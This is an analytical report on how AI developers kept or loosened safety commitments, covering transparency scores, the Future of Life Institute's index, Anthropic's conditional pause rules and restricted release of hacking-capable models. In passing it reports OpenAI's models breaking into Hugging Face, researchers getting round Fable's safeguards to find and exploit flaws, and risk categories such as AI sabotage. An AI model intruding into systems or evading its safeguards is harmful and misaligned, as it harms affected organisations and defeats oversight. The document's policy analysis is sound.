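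The institute also found that, by OpenAI's own disclosure, its employees had been using the model widely for a while before outsiders finished testing it. No other company disclosed the timing of its outside tests relative to internal use, so OpenAI may have been more candid about a common practice. Either way, testing before public release doesn't cover what a model does inside the company beforehand.

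By late 2026 OpenAI was telling reporters that new safety requirements could slow its releases. It was responding to an Axios report that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their leaders would put profit before safety, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. According to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*, OpenAI had also begun to report troubling behaviour by its models more systematically, after admitting that it had reported such behaviour too rarely.

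### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on thirty indicators, counting only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%.

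Companies did best where publishing helped them sell. All sixteen described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every kind of risk listed in the commitments, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the American government's AI safety institute. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise the reward.

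Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results section. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators. Even if the other five had each met two, the average could not exceed 21%. The lower figure fits the scores they describe.

Disclosure about how developers protect their model weights may have improved since. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that eight of the 13 developers they scored described their protections, some for the first time because the researchers had asked. The two studies cover different companies, but they suggest that some companies' earlier failure to disclose had little to do with security, since companies were willing to share the information when asked.

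The White House scores are from a single date, so they can't show whether anyone's conduct got better or worse. They also can't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments attracted companies already doing much of what they promised, the reverse of what happened in Responsible Care.

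### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader in scope. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on a scale where 4.0 is an A and anything below 0.7 is an F.

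| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
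| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall ranking can be a poor guide to developers' testing and transparency. xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba, yet it did better than both on risk assessment and safety frameworks and equalled them on information sharing. It ranked lower largely because of current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of others, including children. This failing is serious, but it is separate from whether a developer tests its models and publishes the results.

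The reviewers decided how much each indicator mattered within an area. The institute kept their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. It gave the six areas equal weight, although information sharing has ten indicators and governance only four. It also assumed that companies' official statements were true, since it could not verify them.

In its summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says it aims to create reputational pressure to counter the rewards of putting profit first. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. Two of the index's indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute lists among its own projects. A company could test thoroughly and publish everything without doing either. The outside panel provides some protection against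 bias, but the institute chose the panel, the indicators and the evidence.

Compared with earlier editions, the index shows more decline than improvement. It began in December 2024. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the index covered seven companies and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind, partly by publishing its whistleblowing policy and sharing information with the institute. The December 2025 edition, announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), added Alibaba and reported a widening gap between the top three companies and the rest. The index added Mistral in 2026.

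Of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and summer 2026, only Meta improved, from D to D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept their grades. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and both xAI and DeepSeek from D to F.

Some of these changes are small. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and one passage of the index gives it a C+. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and responses to serious incidents, that concern harm more than disclosure or testing. xAI's fall is easier to connect with transparency, since it stopped answering the survey, but its poor grade for harms makes that link uncertain too.

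### How much of this did rivals cause?

If one developer had broken its promises because another did, one would expect it to lapse after the other, and for a reason involving that rival. The record on system cards contains little evidence of this pattern. In 2023 OpenAI cited competition as a reason for withholding details of GPT-4, but it was protecting its methods from rivals and did not claim that another developer had stopped publishing first.

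The timing in 2025 looks more suggestive of competitive pressure. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, in January. Within three months, Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. But neither company mentioned DeepSeek in its explanation. DeepSeek had also published its weights and, on the index by Wan and colleagues, disclosed more than Google or OpenAI about how it built its model. Copying DeepSeek would therefore have made both companies more open about training.

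xAI launched Grok 4 after both Google and OpenAI had been late with cards, so it could have been following their example. Yet it had released earlier Grok models without published safety tests too, according to Today Headline, which makes indifference a better explanation. Mistral and most of the Chinese developers had no established practice of publishing such tests to abandon. Hardin notes that self-governance and information sharing are much less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese firms already face regulation of AI at home.

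After Grok 4's release, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI continued to publish safety findings for their major models, and Anthropic did so even for one it withheld. This is further evidence against the idea that developers drop the practice when a competitor does. It is also unsurprising, since publishing these findings takes few resources.

Competition is a stronger explanation for cuts to testing time, because testing delays a product. The Financial Times' sources linked shorter tests at OpenAI to its need to stay ahead, but they were anonymous and described rivalry in general. Even a rival that tested carefully would have put pressure on OpenAI by releasing a good model quickly. According to Hardin, the Future of Life Institute's panel was similarly concerned in July 2025 that competition appeared to be driving companies to neglect safety, but this was the reviewers' judgement and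 they had no way to measure it.

Companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Disclosing a model's training data can help copyright holders sue, and disclosing its risks can help injured customers do the same. Wan and colleagues argue that these pressures can't explain why IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, and they attribute most of the difference to the companies' own choices. The comparison isn't quite fair, because IBM sells mainly to businesses while xAI competes for different customers, and companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more transparent.

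Customers don't seem to reward good documentation of open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough model cards were. Who made the model mattered much more. A developer with a poor model card therefore has little reason to fear losing users, whatever its rivals do.

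The largest companies show signs of a milder influence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that each wants to avoid a very low rank but sees little benefit in a very high one. If they are right, these companies are watching one another, and the standard could fall gradually without any of them standing out. Watching one another can also raise the standard. After the researchers showed companies their provisional scores in 2025 and invited corrections, scores rose by almost ten points on average, partly because companies disclosed more.

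Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. They may have been responding to new laws more than to one another. The most direct evidence that competition affects their commitments is in the same frameworks, where some of the companies have made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do.

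## Why did leading developers make their promises to stop depend on rivals?

Anthropic's first safety framework required it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whether or not its rivals stopped too. Its current framework requires a delay only if Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors, or if every close competitor can show that it is careful. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also include provisions about competitors, but on different terms. Anthropic has given the most detailed explanation of its change, which it made before any rival had put it in the position it feared.

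### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level of ability. It called these levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

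Anthropic also set out how a pause would work. It would test a model every three months, and each time its effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still safely below the next level. If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

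Because a pause would cost money, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Its partners would keep access to existing models during a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said, a little more softly, that the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause.

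Anthropic's policy already committed it to judging a model's danger as if no other advanced AI systems existed. The company explained in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, but not for a commercial rival that merely skipped its safety tests. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, if its own AI could help with defence.

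### The footnote of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic gave itself more room to lower its safeguards in response to rivals. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its policy, the company wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, and the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little to that risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

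This footnote came close to reversing the 2023 position, but Anthropic left it out of its list of the most notable changes in version 2.0, which it still reprints. In that list, Anthropic does state that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The footnote remained in version 2.2 of May 2025, the last version before the rewrite. There Anthropic also described what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It could use quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete weights that it could not secure. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

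Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards that month and later judged that it had done so at reasonable cost. But it had still not written the requirements for ASL-4, which in 2023 it had promised to define before training ASL-3 models. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to prepare the tests for each level that far ahead, and by version 2.2 it promised only to describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. Its promise to stop therefore covered future models whose requirements Anthropic had yet to write.

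### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of anyone else from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it will argue for the industry recommendations and try to set an example, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the two lists separate in version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, the latest version METR listed in November.

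| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument, to a standard that holds against well-funded teams |
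| Carry out sabotage where people rely on it heavily | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate AI research | Security projects, monitoring of all critical development work, behavioural tests, and reports with outside review | A strong argument that neither hostile states, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

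Anthropic also expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for new weapons. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk from AI that automates research, but says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. The split therefore changes little about the protections Anthropic already uses and matters most for the models it considers most dangerous.

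Some of Anthropic's own plans are also looser than the old requirements. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments", and grades itself on them. It appears to work towards these goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal to find ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic judged that it had achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. However, missing a required safeguard under the old policy could stop a model's training, whereas Anthropic only has to say so if it misses a roadmap goal.

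### The three scenarios

The remaining parts of the duty to wait are in an appendix to the new policy. Anthropic calls them its commitments related to competitors, and each applies in one scenario.

In the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario, the company has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would use its lead for safety, much as the leader does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a larger lead permits more safety, but it would not let a rival overtake it.

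The case titled "Competitors have strong safety measures" covers a closer race. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does.

The "general upleveling" scenario concerns individual safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not have to delay anything while it tries. This is the only scenario that does not require a highly capable model.

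"Highly capable" has a narrow meaning. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably largely because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July the company clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A model that could help a well-funded team invent a new biological weapon might meet neither test, in which case neither of the two scenarios that require a delay would apply, however safe Anthropic's rivals were.

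If no scenario applies, the appendix requires no delay, but Anthropic remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic (2026) added wording on this in April and called it a clarification, since the same had been true under version 3.0. The company has used this freedom to delay early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

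When a highly capable model's safeguards are not ready, the current policy imposes a different duty than the last version of the old policy did.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close | Hold back until the required safeguards are in place | Hold back until risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All the close ones have strong safeguards | Hold back until the required safeguards are in place | Hold back until it matches them |
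| It cannot tell how careful they are | Hold back until the required safeguards are in place | No duty to hold back |
| One is crossing a threshold without safeguards and endangering the world | May lower the required safeguards | No duty to hold back |

The biggest change is that the burden of proof has moved from going ahead to stopping, which matters most when Anthropic doesn't know enough about its rivals. Under the old policy, it needed a reason to believe that a rival was dangerous before it could relax its requirements. Now it can go ahead unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clear evidence that they are far behind.

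A rival can therefore release Anthropic from the duty just by being secretive. Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors and thinks each is 90% likely to have strong safeguards. If those chances are independent, it can be only 73% confident that all three do, which may not amount to strong evidence. One company that tests carefully but publishes nothing could keep the condition from being met.

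### What the other companies wrote

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause on competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area, but only after rigorously confirming what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit that it is making the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It promises to share information supporting its claim that they are stronger.

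OpenAI's wording is closer to Anthropic's old footnote than to its new appendix. OpenAI's requirements stand unless it can show that a rival has undercut them, so they stay in force when there is doubt. OpenAI also set a floor, which Anthropic's footnote lacked, by requiring its safeguards to stay stricter than the rival's. Two companies that both adopted this wording could therefore not keep using each other as a reason to cut safeguards. A single careless outsider could still lead both to weaken theirs. If the outsider's safeguards rated 2 out of 10 and theirs rated 8, the floor would let both fall to just above 2, provided each still judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

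Google DeepMind used broader language in the February 2025 version of its framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It added that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it listed no steps it would take before relying on this condition. METR still counted the company among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment, so a framework can contain both a rule for stopping and a general reservation that weakens it.

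Meta's promise depended on rivals less directly. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold, which its 2025 framework defined by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under a literal reading, a model might stay below the threshold because a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible. A less careful rival could then change Meta's obligations even without a clause that mentioned rivals.

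Anthropic's footnote came first, four months before Google DeepMind's passage and six months before OpenAI's clause. This order makes it hard to describe Anthropic as giving way only after its competitors had loosened their rules. It doesn't show that either company copied Anthropic, since all three may have responded to the same pressures.

### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic calls pausing development a collective action problem. It argues that if one company pauses while others train and release models without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how the technology develops. The world could end up less safe than if the company had continued.

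*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* gives a longer explanation, with more weight on problems that have little to do with rivals. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

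Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic also feared that no company could meet the requirements for its higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the American research institute RAND, which judged the strongest of its five security levels for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. This example somewhat overstates the difficulty, because Anthropic now recommends security roughly in line with RAND's second-strongest level.

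A pause commitment exists for cases in which a company can't meet a requirement, so the difficulty of meeting one is not by itself an argument against the commitment. Anthropic's argument also depends on the claim that pausing alone would do more harm than good. How much harm continuing would do depends on the kind of risk. A terrorist who can already get help from an unguarded model gains little from a second one, so a careful company's pause might prevent few attacks. But each model can cause its own accidents. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.6%. One developer's pause would reduce it by about 1.8 percentage points, only slightly less than the 2 points it would remove if the other four posed no risk.

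A better argument for the rewrite is that it was honest. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by making the still-unwritten ASL-4 requirements easy to meet, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, agrees with the company here, preferring openness about constraints to commitments that nobody will follow in practice. Outsiders who rely on a false promise may see less need for regulation, so if Anthropic was never going to stop alone, they are better off knowing it.

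The new commitments might also help rivals trust one another. A company that promises to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful and to prove it, and Anthropic says this could help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom. Such promises make sense in the assurance game, where each side wants to restrain itself if the other will. But they don't require anyone to go first, so two companies that adopted Anthropic's appendix could each wait for the other to produce a strong safety argument, and neither would be breaking its word. Anthropic says it intends to demonstrate its own safety publicly, which would end the deadlock if a rival did the same.

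### The case for keeping the old promise

Critics reply that a promise to stop is useful mainly when competitors keep going. If everyone else has stopped, or nobody is close behind, a company loses little by waiting and hardly needs a promise. The 2023 commitment was valuable because it applied even when a rival would gain from Anthropic's delay. The new appendix removes the duty to stop in many of those situations and keeps it where Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting.

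Anthropic once made a similar argument. In its 2023 footnote, it excluded other developers' models from its assessment of risk because counting them could start a race to the bottom. If each developer compares its model with the most dangerous one available, each can truthfully say it adds little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

Conditional promises also let a company that wants to release a model early use a rival's weak safeguards as an excuse, and the rival can do the same. GovAI worried that other developers would use Anthropic's 2026 update to justify weakening their commitments without adopting its new reports and roadmaps, and thought the net effect would depend partly on how they reacted. That worry is reasonable because companies have followed Anthropic before. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of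 its first policy in 2023, and some companies later introduced filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the result as a "moving goalpost". Anthropic's changes to its thresholds give this some support. Within five months of version 3.0, the company revised its definition of automated AI research twice and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once. It explained each change publicly, and its reasons are plausible, since there is no agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research. But a company that can redefine "highly capable" as its models approach the definition can also postpone its duty to wait, even if it acts in good faith.

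Anthropic's old promise was less firm than it looked, which weakens the critics' assumption that the company would have kept it under pressure. The footnote already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was dangerous enough, Anthropic had not written the requirements for the highest levels, and its board could amend the whole policy. In February 2026, critics lost a public presumption in favour of stopping. Anthropic could have overridden it, but would have had to explain why.

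### A retreat in anticipation

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic described a world in which one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The same words appear in version 3.4, five months later.

By its own account, Anthropic changed its policy because it expected to lose ground to a careless rival if it paused, not because this had already happened. Kennedy, by contrast, decided to resume nuclear tests after a Soviet explosion, and the distillers repealed their advertising ban after Seagram's commercials. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had a threshold of zero for this norm, because it moved before any departure of the kind it feared.

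Defenders can argue that this was the right time to change the policy, because a company that rewrites its rules in a crisis, with a valuable model waiting for release, is more likely to write rules that allow the release. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

But the same sentence also means that the central claim was untested, because no leading developer had paused alone. If one had, its rivals might have raced ahead, or customers, staff or governments might have pressed them to slow down too. Anthropic's experience up to then was mildly encouraging, since the company had introduced ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost and other companies had adopted some of them. That is limited evidence about a pause of many months, which would cost much more.

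The rewrite also went further than it needed to for dealing with a dangerous rival. The old footnote already let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival pressed ahead dangerously. The company could have kept that exception and added OpenAI's conditions, which would have preserved the duty to stop until such a rival appeared. Fear of careless competitors can explain that exception, but not why the duty should also disappear when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic's other reasons, the ambiguous tests and the requirements it might be unable to meet alone, explain that part better.

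### Could an outsider tell whether a condition had been met?

Applying Appendix A requires knowing how capable competitors' unreleased models are and how well competitors protect them. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to decide whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Outsiders know even less, because they can't see Anthropic's unreleased models either. Two honest observers with the same facts could also disagree, because terms such as "significant lead" and "strong evidence" have no numerical definition.

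The old policy also depended on Anthropic's judgement of its own models, which was hard to make, as the ambiguous biology tests show. But that judgement was mainly about one company's models and safeguards, and outsiders could compare its published test results with its published requirements. Now they would have to do something similar for every close competitor, including those that publish almost nothing.

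Anthropic has added some checks. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that must assess whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether it meets the industry recommendations. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because competitors' systems would pose much of that risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how this affected the decision. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy.

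These rules would expose the reasoning to more people, though Anthropic can redact the public version. It must bring in an outside reviewer if the Trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewer sees nearly everything and can publish disagreements. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

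None of these provisions requires Anthropic to announce which of the three scenarios it thinks applies. If Anthropic concluded that one secretive rival had freed it from the duty to wait, it might release a new model on schedule without the public learning of that conclusion. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of its own clause, so outsiders would know when to ask for the evidence.

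## Can developers limit access when similar models are freely available?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news stories. It published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, fearing that people would use it for fake news and spam. It then published larger versions one at a time while watching for misuse. That August, two recent computer science graduates published their own replica of the largest version. They reasoned that others could do the same, so publishing it would add little danger. OpenAI released the original in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and said it had kept to its staged release schedule to give developers of later models a test case.

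OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for almost nine months, but for only six of those was it the only developer able to limit access to such a model. This mattered little because GPT-2 turned out to do little harm. By 2026, developers were withholding models that could break into computers, and freely available models were gaining similar abilities a few months later.

### Who got access in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026 to give the software industry time to prepare before similar abilities spread (Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

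In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements. These criteria are sensible for limiting damage, but they favour large organisations. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but it had admitted about 200, at most one in a thousand.

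*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly in September but kept the model's full cyber abilities for a limited group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) links this caution to a recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that only selected customers in OpenAI's programme for authorised security work could use it at first.

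Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. It had already limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a smaller security model, to governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which offers Gemini for security work, has clearer rules. Google checks an applicant's security history and ethical record, allows only the applicant's internal security teams to use the model, and forbids sharing or reselling access.

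Developers lose much less business if they restrict only a model's dangerous abilities rather than the whole model. By late November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 had safeguards that blocked or limited dangerous work, while vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company that does this loses only the customers who want the dangerous abilities and fail its checks, so it can afford to keep the restriction even if a rival drops its own.

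### When the government decided

Anthropic launched an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. On 12 June the US government ordered it to block both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

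Anthropic complied but disagreed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it described the flaws as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any trick. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day, 19 days after the order, according to *The AI Landscape* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique and, as CyberScoop reported, expected it to stop a larger number of harmless coding requests too. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much broader test than whether someone can get round a safeguard.

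Two weeks after the order, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved, about twenty organisations at first. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to making this process "the long-term default". An executive order in June had set up government vetting for up to 30 days before release and described taking part as voluntary. But OpenAI had a strong reason to take part, because its main rival's best models had just gone offline. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim) calls the result a de facto licensing regime, and welcomes government action but criticises the lack of defined standards.

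The June restrictions are therefore weak evidence that voluntary restraint can survive competition. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview in April is better evidence, because it came before the government stepped in. The Fable order worked only because users could not download the model.

### What a few months can buy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of ability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Estimates for individual models are less precise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the uncertainty range for each score spans more than 10 points.

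The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack, it did worse than a model seven months older that had never led the field in hacking, so the upper estimate of seven months is too low for V4-Pro.

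AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic's partners used that time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and by June Anthropic considered checking, reporting and patching to be the bottleneck. Suppose the software's maintainers can fix 1,500 flaws a month, so that fixing 10,000 takes them nearly seven months. If a free model of similar ability arrives after four months, attackers can use it to look for the 4,000 flaws that remain.

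Announcing a software flaw can give attackers enough information to target anyone who is slow to install the fix. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a small version of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw. The model combined this flaw with another known one into a working attack, which took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40.

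On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's prediction about many companies could still prove right, but a single rival is enough to end the defenders' head start if it publishes its model's weights.

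Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai believes in open weights, so its staged release suggests that less constrained developers can adopt the norm as well as erode it. But two weeks is a short time, enough for maintainers to deal with about 750 more flaws at a rate of 1,500 fixes a month.

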